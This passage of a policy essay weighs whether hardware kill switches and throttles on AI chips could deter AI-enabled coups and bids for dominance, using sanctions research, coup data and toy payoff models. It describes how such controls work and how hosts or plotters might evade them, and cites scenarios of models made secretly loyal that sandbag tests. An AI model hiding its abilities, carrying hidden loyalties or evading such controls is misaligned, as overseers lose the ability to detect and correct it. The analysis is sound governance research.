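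Including threats doesn't remove the selection problem. Governments choose whom to threaten and presumably prefer targets they expect to give in, which makes threats look more effective than they would be against a determined opponent. But some successes are missed, because some governments behave well without being threatened, knowing what would happen otherwise. For example, a coup that plotters abandon because of a kill switch would not appear in any dataset.

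Success also depends on what the target stands to lose. Many of the threats in the newer data concern trade disputes, where a government can give in by dropping a tariff or a subsidy. In Hufbauer's collection, sanctions aimed at modest policy changes succeeded in 51 per cent of 43 cases, and those aimed at changing a regime or bringing about democracy in 31 per cent of 80. Plotters who may go to prison if they stop are closer to the second group, and perhaps harder to sway than most of it. A shutdown has one advantage over ordinary sanctions, though, because it doesn't have to change the plotters' minds if it takes away the AI they need.

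Some evidence suggests that carrying out one threat makes the next more effective. Timothy Peterson (2013) found that countries were more likely to give in to an American sanctions threat if the United States had recently punished another country that resisted, and less likely if it had recently backed down. This supports the idea that a holder with switches over several hosts could build a reputation, but the United States has a very large supply of sanctions and can lift and reimpose them at will.

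### What lets a lever survive its use

Europe replaced most of its Russian gas in two years, while the rest of the world still relied on Chinese rare-earth refining after fifteen. Other countries already had gas to sell, so Europe needed only to outbid other buyers and build terminals to unload it. Rare-earth buyers had to recreate skills and whole stages of production that had largely disappeared outside China. Building work doesn't explain the difference, since gas terminals and refineries are both large industrial plants.

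AI chips look much more like rare earths, because a domestic industry takes so long to build. A holder that shut down a host's compute could reasonably expect that the host would still want the holder's chips several years later. But plotters may need only a fraction of the compute that the whole economy uses, so the holder could lose the power to stop a plot while it still had power over the economy.

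The effect of a cut-off also depends on the type of switch. Just Security notes that a solar panel goes on producing power for 25 to 30 years after a country installs it, whoever made it. An ordinary AI chip also keeps working, though for a much shorter time, so an export ban hurts slowly and gives the host time to look for substitutes. A chip that needs continue messages is more like a gas boiler, which is useless on the day the supply stops. The first shutdown is therefore far more powerful than an export ban, but it also gives the host a stronger reason to prevent a second.

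The holder of a kill switch over AI chips still has an advantage because alternatives are scarce. China makes too few chips to replace a large host's fleet, and even the United States depends on its allies' factories and machines. But one successful competitor can free many hosts at once, as BeiDou did for Pakistan and Iran. China's behaviour after 2010 suggests that the holder could respond by going back to selling good chips cheaply and letting the competitor fail. That works only if hosts buy on price, and Beijing has already told its companies to avoid a better American chip.

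A host's response may depend most on whether it expects another cut-off, and that expectation has little to do with how bad the first one was. Europe bought more Russian gas after losing supplies in 2009, yet it built Galileo without ever having lost GPS. In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner argues that a target resists harder if it expects more conflict with the sender, because any concession will weaken it in the next dispute. A friendly target can give in without that worry. Governments are also quicker to sanction their enemies, so they tend to use sanctions where sanctions work least well.

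Whether a kill switch over AI chips would work only once depends, like trust in its holder, on why the holder used it and who governs the host country afterwards. A host that lost its compute in a tariff dispute would expect to lose it again in the next one and would pay heavily for a substitute. A government that a shutdown saved from a coup might expect another shutdown only if someone attempted another coup.

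## Could a switch be built for repeated use?

Hosts look for substitutes because shutdowns are damaging and they can't predict the next one. A holder that wants to use its switch more than once can therefore try to do less damage each time, or give up some of its freedom to decide when to act. Either change may also make the switch less frightening to plotters.

### Slowing the chips down

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a way to slow an AI chip without stopping it. The method is meant to restrain AI systems that misbehave, but a foreign holder of the switch could use the same circuits.

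An AI chip can do arithmetic faster than its main memory can supply data, so it keeps the data it will need soon in a small, fast store called a cache. The design restricts the flow of data to the arithmetic circuits without changing the circuits themselves. It can shrink the cache, delay its output, limit how often it supplies data, or restrict access to a second, smaller store. Chip designers already use similar circuits for other purposes, and each control would be small, adding at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements.

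The researchers tested the controls in a software simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, using the main calculations from three openly available language models. A language model first reads a prompt and then writes an answer. Shrinking the cache to an eighth of its size cut reading speed by 80 per cent but writing speed by only 3 per cent. Making the cache eight times slower to reply had the opposite effect. A holder would therefore need at least two of the controls to slow both stages. The slowest control took full effect within 80,000 clock cycles, which is about 57 millionths of a second on an A100. (The paper says 50 milliseconds, apparently a slip.)

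The tests also covered six programs that don't use language models, including scientific and graphics software. Most slowed far less than the AI did, although one simulation that relies on the smaller store was an exception. Switching off some of the chip's processing cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

A throttled data centre could therefore still do a good deal of ordinary computing. But a language model used by a hospital does the same kind of arithmetic as one used by someone plotting harm, so the throttle would slow both.

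In the earlier example, where the plotters need 50 units of compute, a full shutdown of 70 units leaves them with 30. Slowing those 70 units by 80 per cent leaves the equivalent of 44. If the host adds 5 units a month, the plotters make up the difference in about five weeks, compared with four months after a shutdown. Halving the chips' speed leaves 65 units, which is more than the plotters need. With these numbers, a slowdown has to exceed 71 per cent to delay them.

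Those calculations assume that the plotters get all the remaining compute. If they control the government, they probably will, and hospitals and businesses will have to wait. A mild slowdown could then hurt the public while the plot continued at full speed.

Ma and Forzani don't design the trigger, but mention that a trusted authority could send the chip a signed command. The chip's owner could block this command like any other stop command, so a foreign holder of the switch would have to make the chip run slowly by default and send continue messages that unlock full speed. They also assume that an attacker can't alter the chip, which is a strong assumption if the attacker is a state with its own laboratories. They didn't test training or build a physical chip.

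### Cutting off one user at a time

A more selective holder could suspend one data centre, one customer or one kind of work, but it would have to know what it was switching off. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign.

To suspend a site, the holder needs an accurate register of which chips are in which building. A chip can help prove its location by answering a message from a trusted computer, since a quick reply means it can't be far away. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, this usually identifies only the country, but using a trusted computer very close to the chip could give a much more precise location. The host would have to let the holder put such computers near its data centres.

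Suspending a user is harder because the switch's holder can't tell from a chip who benefits from its work. The holder would need the cloud company's customer records, and plotters could rent computing in the health ministry's name.

To suspend one kind of work, the holder needs to know what the chips are computing. The same study proposes a guarantee processor, a security chip that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It could issue signed receipts showing, for example, how much computation went into a model, without revealing the model itself. But the processor can't show what people do with the results. A search for flaws in a computer network looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them. Software that searches messages for tax fraud probably looks much like software that searches them for supporters of the opposition.

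It is easier to list the work that must continue. Under the study's proposal, authorities could sign a particular model, with its safeguards, as safe, and chips would keep running it even after their general permission had expired. A model that reads X-rays would be a good candidate, but a general-purpose assistant would be a poor one because plotters could use it too. The switch's holder couldn't withdraw the approval if somebody later found a way to misuse the model.

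Exempting hospitals makes a shutdown less cruel and less immediately damaging to the holder. It also helps the plotters a little. Suppose 5 of the 30 units outside the switch serve hospitals, and the plotters don't dare take them. With the other 25 units, the outage lasts five months. If the hospitals can move their work to exempt chips, the plotters get all 30 units and the outage lasts four months.

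A fixed end date for the suspension would reassure the host, but patient plotters would also know how long to wait. If the holder can keep renewing the suspension, the host has less reason to trust the date.

### Rules agreed in advance

The binding rules that Chavez wants would protect allies and trusted partners that meet their security commitments. Washington could cut them off only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions, diverting technology to banned users, prohibited military or intelligence use, a serious security breach or the theft of model weights. Normally it would have to name the law it was using, give notice and give the partner a chance to fix the problem. It would try lesser steps first, such as slowing the service or supervising a handover, and would keep essential public services running even during a full cut-off. It could move faster in narrowly defined emergencies.

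The US government has softened cut-offs before. Chavez notes that it let American users of Kaspersky software keep receiving updates for a time after a ban, and licensed Huawei to keep existing networks running. But no rule required officials to do this.

These rules should help preserve trust, because a host that knows the grounds for using the switch can avoid them. They are less suited to a power grab, since Chavez is writing about ordinary disputes between partners and the list does not mention coups. Using AI to spy on the opposition might count as prohibited intelligence use, but an agreement meant to prevent power grabs would need to prohibit it explicitly.

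The notice period is a bigger problem. Thirty days is reasonable for a ministry that has lost track of some chips, but it gives plotters a month to finish or find other compute. The holder would have to use the emergency track against them, and a host would want to know who decides what counts as an emergency.

### How solid is an "ironclad" promise?

The "ironclad" American assurance to the United Arab Emirates shows how strong such a promise can be and how easily it could be undone. The two governments agreed on an AI partnership in 2025. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* called the prospect of wider access to advanced chips a major turnaround, after Washington had restricted sales for years, partly to keep chips from reaching China.

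After a meeting in March 2026, the State Department restated the promise of continued chip access, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026) reports that in May the Emirati ambassador announced the first shipment and said "we are not hedging, we are not diversifying". The statement is consistent with the idea that assurances reduce hedging, but it is weak evidence, since an ambassador celebrating a delivery in Washington would probably say this anyway.

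The promise became firmer on 10 July, the day after Chavez's article appeared, when a final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the Emirates more favourable treatment under the export regulations. According to Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, the Emirati government and certain approved companies, including the Emirati AI firm G42, can now receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each export.

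A regulation is harder to ignore than a press statement, but the agency that wrote it can replace it. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, reports that the agency's reasons included Emirati help during Operation Epic Fury, an American military operation. A future president may give that help less weight. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide framework for AI chip exports. The Trump administration then stopped enforcing it, according to a guide on Mondaq.

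Chavez calls the general problem "permanent power, temporary restraint". The power to cut off a partner comes from laws passed by Congress, while most promises not to use it rest on executive decisions that the next administration can reverse. Chavez would therefore test the new limits in export deals and eventually write them into law. Even before then, breaking a repeated public promise would hurt an administration politically, much like the penalties a holder could use to bind itself.

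The Emirati promise also has the wrong condition for a switch against power grabs, because it depends on security compliance. A faction that seized power in Abu Dhabi and guarded the chips carefully could argue that it still qualified.

### Rules built into the chip

A host would depend less on American politics if the chip itself enforced the agreement. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would put the AI chip and a guarantee processor in a tamper-proof case. The processor would follow rules that both sides had approved and stop the chip if anyone broke them. The holder could not stop the chip over an unrelated tariff dispute unless the rules allowed that.

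Both sides would first have to trust the hardware. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest publishing the design and having experts from both sides justify each choice. If the two sides can't cooperate that closely, each could build the protective case for the other's chips, so that neither knew how to open its own. The two sides could also put a processor from each in every device and lock the chip if the processors disagreed. That would protect against secret flaws, but it might give each side a new kill switch, since either could make its own processor disagree on purpose.

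Inspectors could dismantle a random sample of finished chips. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one from a doctored batch of 1,000. For a batch of 5,000, the chance would be over 99 per cent. Plotters who need thousands of doctored chips would therefore struggle to get them through the factory undetected.

The rules can cover only what the processor can detect. It could stop a chip that detects tampering, or block the training of a very large model without several governments' signatures, but it couldn't assess a political event such as a postponed election. David Dalrymple, who devised the original concept, wanted chips to enforce the rules entirely by themselves, without reporting to anyone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that this is probably infeasible, at least at first, partly because a chip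 can't detect malicious intent.

Aarne and Petrie mention an idea in a footnote that may be more useful against coups. They point out that whoever controls the AI in a largely AI-based army effectively controls the country, so hardware guarantees could help keep the army under democratic, civilian control. For example, a military AI might accept certain orders only if both the president and parliament had signed them. This would work well against a coup by colonels, but less well against one by a president whose party controls parliament. It would also be hard to build, because an army could swap the restricted chips for ordinary ones.

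### Who may change the rules?

AI changes quickly, so the rules would need updates. In Aarne and Petrie's basic scheme, a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each new version of them. A version expires after, say, three months, and the chips then lock unless they have received a new one. If the approvers can't agree, some fraction of them can extend the old version.

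The size of that fraction determines whether anyone still holds a kill switch. If every approver must sign an extension, any one of them can stop all the chips by refusing. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips could use this to disable everyone else's. If one signature is enough, no approver can stop the chips alone, but a host could keep extending an old, lax version in some of its data centres after agreeing to a stricter one. Aarne and Petrie suggest making the signing device number everything it signs, so that it can't approve two conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

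Voting has similar problems. Suppose an update needs seven votes out of ten. A host with three votes couldn't stop the others from adding a rule that slows only its chips. A fourth vote would let it block any update, but plotters who took over its government would gain the same power.

If a switch is meant to prevent power grabs, the host should probably be able to veto new grounds for a shutdown, but not a shutdown on grounds it has already accepted. The negotiators would then have to get the rules for a shutdown right before anyone attempted a power grab. They would also have to agree on who could change those rules later, because the host could use its veto to block a fix to a loophole.

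One way to reassure hosts is a ratchet, under which rules can only become looser. This would prevent anyone from adding new grounds for stopping the chips, but it would also make it impossible to force plotters to install a security fix.

A host that can make its own chips could still leave gradually by producing ones without the guarantee. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of an AI race to ask when two powers would stay in such an agreement. If staying is worth 1 and winning the race after breaking out is worth 1.5, with a 75 per cent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs, breaking out is worth

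(1 − p) × 0.75 × 1.5

where p is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and losing and catastrophe both count as zero. A government should stay if p is above about 11 per cent. But someone hoping to rule for life may want to win much more than that. If winning is worth 5, breaking out is a good bet unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds 73 per cent. An agreement can therefore satisfy an ordinary government and fail to restrain plotters who take its place.

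### Is a milder measure worth using?

The holder's rule from earlier can show whether a mild measure is an improvement. The table applies it to the earlier full shutdown and to a hypothetical slowdown. Both cases assume that the switch is worth 40 to the holder and would survive if the holder did nothing.

| | Full shutdown | Slowdown, host stays calm | Slowdown, host rebuilds |
|---|---|---|---|
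| Cut in the grab's chance of success | 30 points | 12 points | 12 points |
| Immediate cost | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance the switch survives its use | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Harm needed to justify it | 167 | 50 | 183 |

If the host stays calm, the holder can respond to much smaller abuses. In the spying example, where success would do the holder harm of 80, a slowdown is worthwhile but a shutdown isn't. Above harm of about 244, a shutdown is better. But if the switch has less than a 55 per cent chance of surviving a slowdown, the slowdown is harder to justify than a full shutdown, because it would alarm the host for very little benefit.

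Even the better slowdown doesn't deter the plotters in the earlier example, who have a 60 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100. The slowdown reduces that chance to 48 per cent, so if it also does them damage of 15, they still expect to come out 33 ahead. The holder could use the slowdown repeatedly without deterring them. To deter them, it would have to combine the slowdown with a credible threat of a full shutdown, and plotters would try to keep each step small enough to provoke only the slowdown. Steps that do harm of 40 each, as in the earlier salami example, wouldn't provoke even that.

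A slowdown also gives the host practice. Its engineers learn which work to postpone and which machines to rely on, much as GPS users learned to correct the blurred signal. Suppose each slowdown prompts the host to add 10 units that the switch can't reach. A full shutdown that would originally have delayed the plotters by four months would delay them by two months after the first slowdown and wouldn't delay them at all after the second.

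The easiest shutdown to repeat may be one the host asks for. Aarne and Petrie consider a government that reports some of its chips missing, perhaps because they were stolen or because it has hidden them in a secret data centre. The holder of the switch can let those chips' permissions lapse. The host loses the use of those chips only if it was hiding them. If this happened every few months, plotters would see that the switch works, but they would learn little about whether the holder would dare to use it against a government.

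## Which power grabs could the threat deter?

The effect of a shutdown on plotters depends on what they need AI for and how soon. It would affect an officer who plans to take the capital tonight very differently from a president who plans to stay in office for thirty years.

*AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways in which AI could help someone take over a country. Most involve a military coup, an elected leader gradually removing the checks on his power, or a seizure of power by people who run an AI company or a government AI project. The table adds a power grab between countries, in which the country that leads in AI uses its lead to dominate the others.

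| | Sudden military coup | Elected leader's gradual removal of checks | Seizure by a company or project faction | Leading state's bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it visible in time? | Rarely | The steps are, the plan isn't | Hard to see from abroad | Probably, but open to dispute |
| Does it need the compute under the switch? | Little on the day, more afterwards | Only some of it | A great deal, until the model is trained | A great deal throughout |
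| Would the outage outlast that need? | Only if it starts early enough | No | Yes, during training | Probably |
| How badly would success hurt the holder? | Usually moderately | Slowly and mildly | Badly, if the holder uses the company's AI | Extremely |
| Would it end the switch anyway? | Probably | Only near the end | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Could the threat deter it? | Somewhat | Hardly, and a friendly holder may not want to act | Yes, if the holder acts early | Yes, unless a shutdown would ruin the holder |

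These answers are judgements, and they depend on which country hosts the compute. *AI-enabled coups* warns that whoever seized power in the country leading in AI might end up controlling the rest of the world, so a coup there could turn into a bid for global dominance. America's allies would therefore have more to fear from a coup in the United States than the United States would from a coup in Malaysia.

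### A coup that is over in three days

Officers who plan a coup try to stay hidden until they move, but many are discovered first. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a register at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026. In 281 of them, the conspirators never made an attempt. Of the other 880, 472 (54 per cent) succeeded. Presumably the host's own police discover most of the plots that are exposed in advance, and a foreign holder would hear about them later, if at all.

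The holder would then have very little time. Suppose the plotters need three days to take the capital, the chips need a new continue message every day, and the holder's cabinet takes two days to decide. The chips might stop on the third day, when the plotters have almost finished. If the chips needed a message only once a month, the plotters could be in office for weeks before the chips stopped.

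It's also unclear whom a shutdown during a coup would hurt. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, a few officers hack the AI system that most of the army relies on for strategic advice, and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. Stopping that system would hurt the plotters, because coups often succeed by looking inevitable. In another scenario, a president hacks the army's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. The loyal part of the army might then need its own AI to regain control, and a shutdown would disable that AI too.

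The threat has more force against what the plotters want to do after the coup. Without compute, a junta couldn't replace strikers with AI and would have to persuade people to come to work, as juntas do now. It would have to do this while it was weak. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* finds that leaders who come to power in coups lose office significantly sooner than leaders who prolong their own rule illegally. A four-month outage could therefore matter a good deal, even if it began a week too late to stop the coup.

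To deter this type of coup, the holder would do better to threaten a long outage afterward than to promise to interrupt the coup itself. The plotters might still go ahead, because many people have wanted to rule countries that had no AI.

### A president in no hurry

An elected leader can use AI to watch opponents, find legal loopholes and enforce neglected laws against people he dislikes. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, according to *AI-enabled coups*, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit. But hardly any of this work is urgent, and much of it needs only a modest amount of compute.

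Suppose a president spends five years weakening the courts and bending the election rules. He has a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, and success would do the holder harm of 100. A four-month shutdown would interrupt his surveillance, but he can wait, so it lowers his chances by only 5 percentage points. These are invented numbers in the same units as before:

- The shutdown avoids an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5.
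- Its immediate cost to the holder is 10.
- The switch is worth 40 and has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if the holder does nothing, which adds 36 to the cost.

The holder would lose 46 to gain 5. It shouldn't act even if it could use the switch as often as it liked, because 5 is less than 10. The single-use objection is correct that the holder shouldn't act in this case, but the reason is that the outage is too short to disrupt such a slow plan.

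The president can work this out too. If the prize is worth 100 to him and the popularity he would lose in a shutdown is worth 10, the chance of a shutdown needed to deter him is 60 ÷ (5 + 10), or 4, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1.

Now suppose that in the fourth year the president expects to lose the next election, so he decides to cancel it and use AI to control the protests. He needs a lot of compute within ten weeks, and a shutdown would lower his chances by 30 points. If he won, he would get rid of the switch, so its chance of surviving if the holder does nothing falls to 40 per cent. The avoided harm is now 30, slightly more than the total loss from acting of 10 + 16 = 26, so the holder should act. The threat might therefore deter this final step even if it is useless against four years of salami tactics, provided that the president hasn't already built up enough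 compute of his own.

The calculation leaves out whether the holder's ministers would want to do this to a colleague. They meet this president at summits, he won his first election fairly, and they may need his help on another matter soon. Palestini's *Regional democracy protection* reviews three decades of research on regional organisations that promise to defend democracy among their members. Heads of government make the decisions in these organisations, and they are more willing to intervene when a fellow leader is under threat than when a fellow leader is the offender. The European Union often imposes sanctions on non-member countries for violating democratic institutions. When the governments of Hungary and Poland weakened democratic institutions at home, the EU started legal proceedings but did not suspend either country's membership rights, although its treaty allows this.

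If European governments wouldn't take away Hungary's vote, it is hard to imagine them taking away its data centres.

### A seizure from inside an AI project

The people who run a leading AI project could take power without holding any office. In one scenario in *AI-enabled coups*, a company replaces all its staff with AI and builds a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones. In another, the head of a government project has his AI systems make every later generation secretly loyal to him, including the systems the army buys.

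A foreign government would struggle to detect either plot. A company with no human employees has no whistleblowers, and a secretly loyal model could hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly in tests. The government might notice an unusually large training run, but AI companies routinely carry out large training runs.

However, the plot depends heavily on compute, because the AI workforce does all the research, and it is much easier to cut off a company faction's compute than a government's. In the earlier example, the plotters need 50 units, and 30 units lie outside the switch, in places such as army bases and universities. Unlike a chief executive, a president can requisition those machines. If the faction could use only 5 of those units, and received all 5 of the host's new units each month, the outage would last (50 − 5) ÷ 5 = 9 months, compared with 4 for a president. The host government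 could also stop the new chips once it understood what was happening.

The holder may also have more at stake than in an ordinary coup. If its own ministries and armed forces use the company's models, a hidden loyalty in those models threatens the holder too. A shutdown would also do more harm to the holder in that case, because it would cut off the holder's own AI supplier. A legal order against the company alone would do less damage than shutting down the whole host, but either the company's home government would have to be willing to issue it or the holder would have to have jurisdiction over the company.

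*AI-enabled coups* suggests that many people who might seize power are opportunists, who would try only if they had an easy chance. Even an unreliable threat could therefore deter some of them. An executive with a comfortable life who has ended up controlling the world's best AI may decide that a one-in-three chance of losing the data centres is reason enough not to try. The same risk probably wouldn't stop someone who has spent ten years planning a coup.

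### An open bid for dominance

Suppose the leading AI state announces that it will build superintelligence alone and that other countries will have to accept its terms. A foreign holder of a kill switch can still stop most of that state's compute. The state has a 60 per cent chance of success, which a shutdown would lower by 40 points. Success would do the holder harm of 1,000. The state has a large economy and can retaliate, so a shutdown would immediately do the holder harm of 100. The switch is still worth 40, but it has only a 10 per cent chance of surviving if the holder waits.

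A shutdown avoids an expected harm of 400 and causes a loss of 104. Only 4 of that loss comes from using up the switch, so it hardly matters whether the switch works once or many times. If the prize is worth 100 to the leading state's rulers and a shutdown would do them damage of 50, they should abandon the power grab once they put the chance of a shutdown above 60 ÷ (40 + 50), or 67 per cent. A holder facing a loss of 1,000 can plausibly convince them that the chance is that high.

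Few governments would make such an announcement, though. The holder would more likely see a secretive project and a lot of new data centres, and somebody would have to decide what they meant. Let c be the holder's confidence that it is looking at a real bid. If it is wrong, the shutdown avoids nothing, and the switch would have survived. So the holder should act if

400c > 100 + 40 × [0.1c + (1 − c)]

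which means that c must be above about 32 per cent. Critics of the US–China deal object that it has no clear warning signal. With these numbers, a holder that would lose little from a shutdown can act on quite a poor signal. If the two economies depended on each other so much that a shutdown cost the holder 300, it would have to be 78 per cent sure. The lack of a signal is therefore a much bigger problem between two equal rivals than it is for a holder whose own compute is safe. (A holder that acts at 32 per cent will often be wrong, which is a good reason for a host to be nervous about agreeing to the switch.)

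The weak point in this case is the assumption that a shutdown would lower the state's chances by 40 points. The state that leads in AI is also the most likely to have its own chip factories, a large reserve of older chips and hackers who can attack the switch. If a shutdown lowered its chances by only 10 points, the avoided harm would be 100, and the holder would do slightly better by keeping quiet. The threat is therefore strongest against a leading state that still imports most of its chips.

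### When the model already exists

All four verdicts assume that plotters need a large amount of compute, which may stop being true once they have a trained model.

*AI-enabled coups* estimates that by 2030 a leading company could probably run millions or billions of copies of an AI that matches top human experts, if the AI needed no more computation than a human brain. If the company could run a billion copies, one per cent of its compute would run ten million, which is still a large workforce for a coup. If a faction hid that one per cent somewhere the switch couldn't reach, a shutdown wouldn't interrupt its plans.

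A shutdown might even help the faction. Before it, the government and rival companies had the other 99 per cent of the compute and could use it to find and repair hacked systems. Afterwards, the faction might be the only group with much AI.

Secret loyalties are even harder to deter, because the preparation is finished long before anyone commits an obvious crime. Once the army has deployed AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person, that person can order a coup at any time. If those systems run on chips inside drones and vehicles, the switch holder could stop them only if the army had put a foreign kill switch in its own weapons, which generals seem unlikely to accept.

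A switch can help against such a faction only if its holder acts during training, when the holder has the least evidence of a plot. At that stage, it may be better to use the hardware to produce signed records of how much computation went into a model, because the host's own government could then ask what the model was for.

### When the government asks for a shutdown

A government facing a coup or a rogue AI company might want the foreign holder of the kill switch to shut off the compute, which reverses the usual argument for saving the switch.

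Suppose a faction has a 60 per cent chance of overthrowing the government and would remove the switch if it won. If the holder does nothing, the switch survives 40 per cent of the time. If a shutdown halves the faction's chances and the rescued government always keeps the switch, the switch survives 70 per cent of the time. If the switch is worth 40 to the holder, that 30-point increase is worth 12, on top of the harm avoided. If the rescued government kept the switch only half the time, the switch would survive 35 per cent of the time, and its expected value to the holder would be just 2 lower than if the holder had done nothing.

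The host is also unlikely to retaliate against a shutdown it requested, and its engineers could tell the holder which machines to leave running. This is probably the most favourable case for a foreign switch.

However, somebody has to decide who the government is, and a crisis is a bad time to do it. In 2012 Paraguay's Congress removed President Fernando Lugo in a hasty impeachment that the constitution allowed. According to Palestini, the neighbouring governments called it undemocratic and two regional organisations suspended Paraguay, but the Organization of American States did not. If there had been a kill switch, Lugo and his successor might both have contacted the control centre, each claiming to be the legitimate president.

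A leader trying to hold on to power unlawfully could also request a shutdown. Cottiero (2020) argues that some leaders of unstable, semi-authoritarian countries deepen their cooperation with neighbouring leaders to survive. These leaders are likely to use violence at home, which could lead to criminal charges if they lost power. Such a leader could call a lawful challenge a coup and ask for the opposition's computing to be shut down. The treaty could guard against this by naming several people who may request a shutdown, such as the president, the speaker of parliament and the chief justice, and requiring two of them to agree. This safeguard would no longer help once the president had appointed the other two officials.

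### When the usurper blames foreigners

*AI-enabled coups* describes a scenario in which a head of state secretly attacks his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and uses the attack to justify emergency powers. If a foreign government used a kill switch, he would not need to stage an attack, because that government would have shut down the country's computers and admitted it.

Recent coup leaders already use a version of this. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the method that has worked since 2020 is to wait out international pressure, blame regional organisations or former colonial powers, and find like-minded allies. *Western Sanctions and Coups d'État* (Langer, 2024) cites several studies in which sanctions made a government more popular because people rallied to it against an outside threat.

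Suppose losing his compute in a shutdown lowers a usurper's chances by 30 points, but public anger at the holder raises them by 15. The damage he suffers also falls from 50 to 20, because voters no longer blame him for the closed offices. To deter him, the probability of a shutdown would then have to be 60 ÷ (15 + 20), or about 1.7. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the threat can't deter him. If the anger helped him more than losing the compute hurt him, he would want a shutdown and might provoke one by expelling the inspectors a week before a referendum.

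Claiming to stand for a nation under attack works best for a leader who is already popular and has television stations to tell his side of the story. A chief executive with a drone army can't easily do the same. The claim also works better when the holder of the kill switch is an old enemy or former colonial ruler than when it is a group of allies whose conditions the host's parliament approved in public.

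### Do outside threats stop coups?

Nobody has tried to stop a coup by switching off AI. The closest evidence concerns regional organisations that promise to punish members whose governments come to power by force.

Langer uses a simple formula for the plotters' decision. They expect to get

p × B + (1 − p) × C

where p is their chance of success, B is what they gain by winning and C is the usually negative payoff if they fail. They attempt a coup if this is better than carrying on as they are. Suspending a country or refusing to recognise its new rulers lowers B. A kill switch can lower B too, but its special attraction is that it may lower p by taking away the plotters' tools. So research on regional organisations can show whether plotters pay attention to foreign threats at all, but it can't show what happens when the threat is to the coup itself.

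Democracy clauses are treaty terms that require members to be democracies and set penalties, including suspension, for any that stop. Jacob Wobig studied them in his dissertation, *Regional regimes for the defense of democracy and coups d'etat* (2013), and in a 2015 journal article. Eight organisations had such clauses. Between 1991 and 2008, states subject to them were less likely to experience a coup attempt, and any attempts there were less likely to succeed. The evidence varied widely from case to case, and Wobig calls the treaties promising but not yet proven. A blog post, *Coup D' tat Prevention* (2017), reproduces what appears to be the dissertation's abstract and introduction.

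Governments that join a club of democracies may already have loyal armies, so the comparison can't fully isolate the effect of the treaty. Case studies of Honduras, Mali and Thailand do suggest that coup leaders think about the treaties, but partly to get round them. When Honduran soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country in June 2009, Congress accepted a resignation letter that he had supposedly written three days before, and his replacement called the transfer of power "absolutely legal". No country recognised the new government, and sanctions may have cost Honduras as much as $2 billion. The government held out for five months until an election, and over the next two years most countries recognised the winner.

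After the 2009 coup in Honduras, foreign governments coordinated well and imposed a heavy penalty, but the people who had removed President Zelaya only had to hold out until the November election. A patient plotter would wait out a compute outage in the same way.

Africa has a longer record. Souaré (2014), in *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d’état*, counts 88 successful military coups on the continent between 1952 and 2012. Of these, 63 took place before 1990, 15 between 1990 and July 2000, and 10 after July 2000, when African governments adopted a declaration that banned military coups and threatened sanctions. The rate fell from about 1.7 a year before 1990 to 1.4 in the 1990s and 0.8 after the declaration.

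Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014*, tested whether the African Union's threat of sanctions explains the decline in African coups. They found that the threat was associated with a meaningful drop in coup activity, larger than the one associated with the end of the Cold War. They had expected the threat to work less well against states over which the African Union has little leverage, but it worked equally well there. This could mean that plotters care about being outcasts even when the material penalty is small, or that something else was making coups rarer everywhere.

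Coups later became more frequent again. Africa had more successful coups in 2021 than in any year since 1999, according to ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation. *Coup d’état continues to surge as the African Union and regional bodies* (Dersso and Shewadeg, 2025) counts eleven coups in nine African states from 2020 to December 2025. That is about 1.8 a year, slightly above the rate before 1990, though the two counts may define a coup differently.

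According to ISS Africa's *Why aren’t sanctions preventing coups in Africa?*, the African Union had imposed its most visible penalty, suspension, on every country with a coup since 2003 except Chad. But Dersso and Shewadeg argue that it stopped enforcing a less visible rule, which bars coup leaders from standing in the election that is meant to restore constitutional order. In Chad, the general whom the army installed in 2021 ran for president in 2024. In Gabon, the officer who led the 2023 coup won about 90 per cent of the vote in April 2025, and the African Union lifted the country's suspension. Officers elsewhere could see that a coup now led to recognition after a year or two.

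If Dersso and Shewadeg are right, a holder should focus less on how dramatic its shutdown is and more on the conditions for switching the chips back on. A holder that restored the compute as soon as the new ruler held a vote would be offering the same bargain as in Gabon. But their article is a policy argument and doesn't test other explanations. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Revisiting Coup Contagion* (2023) also argues that inconsistent responses, including by the United States, weakened the rule against coups, but it points to deeper local causes as well, particularly in the Sahel and Central Africa. An army that is losing a war against insurgents may give little thought to its country's seat at the African Union.

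Foreign backers also weaken the threat. *Contesting the Anti-Coup Norm*, a study of the response to Myanmar's 2021 coup, accepts evidence that international rules have made coup attempts rarer but notes that coup leaders often find allies who quietly tolerate or actively support them. After a kill switch is used, a country with spare chips could be such an ally. In a small host country, it could end the outage within weeks, because a few shiploads of chips might cover everything the new rulers needed.

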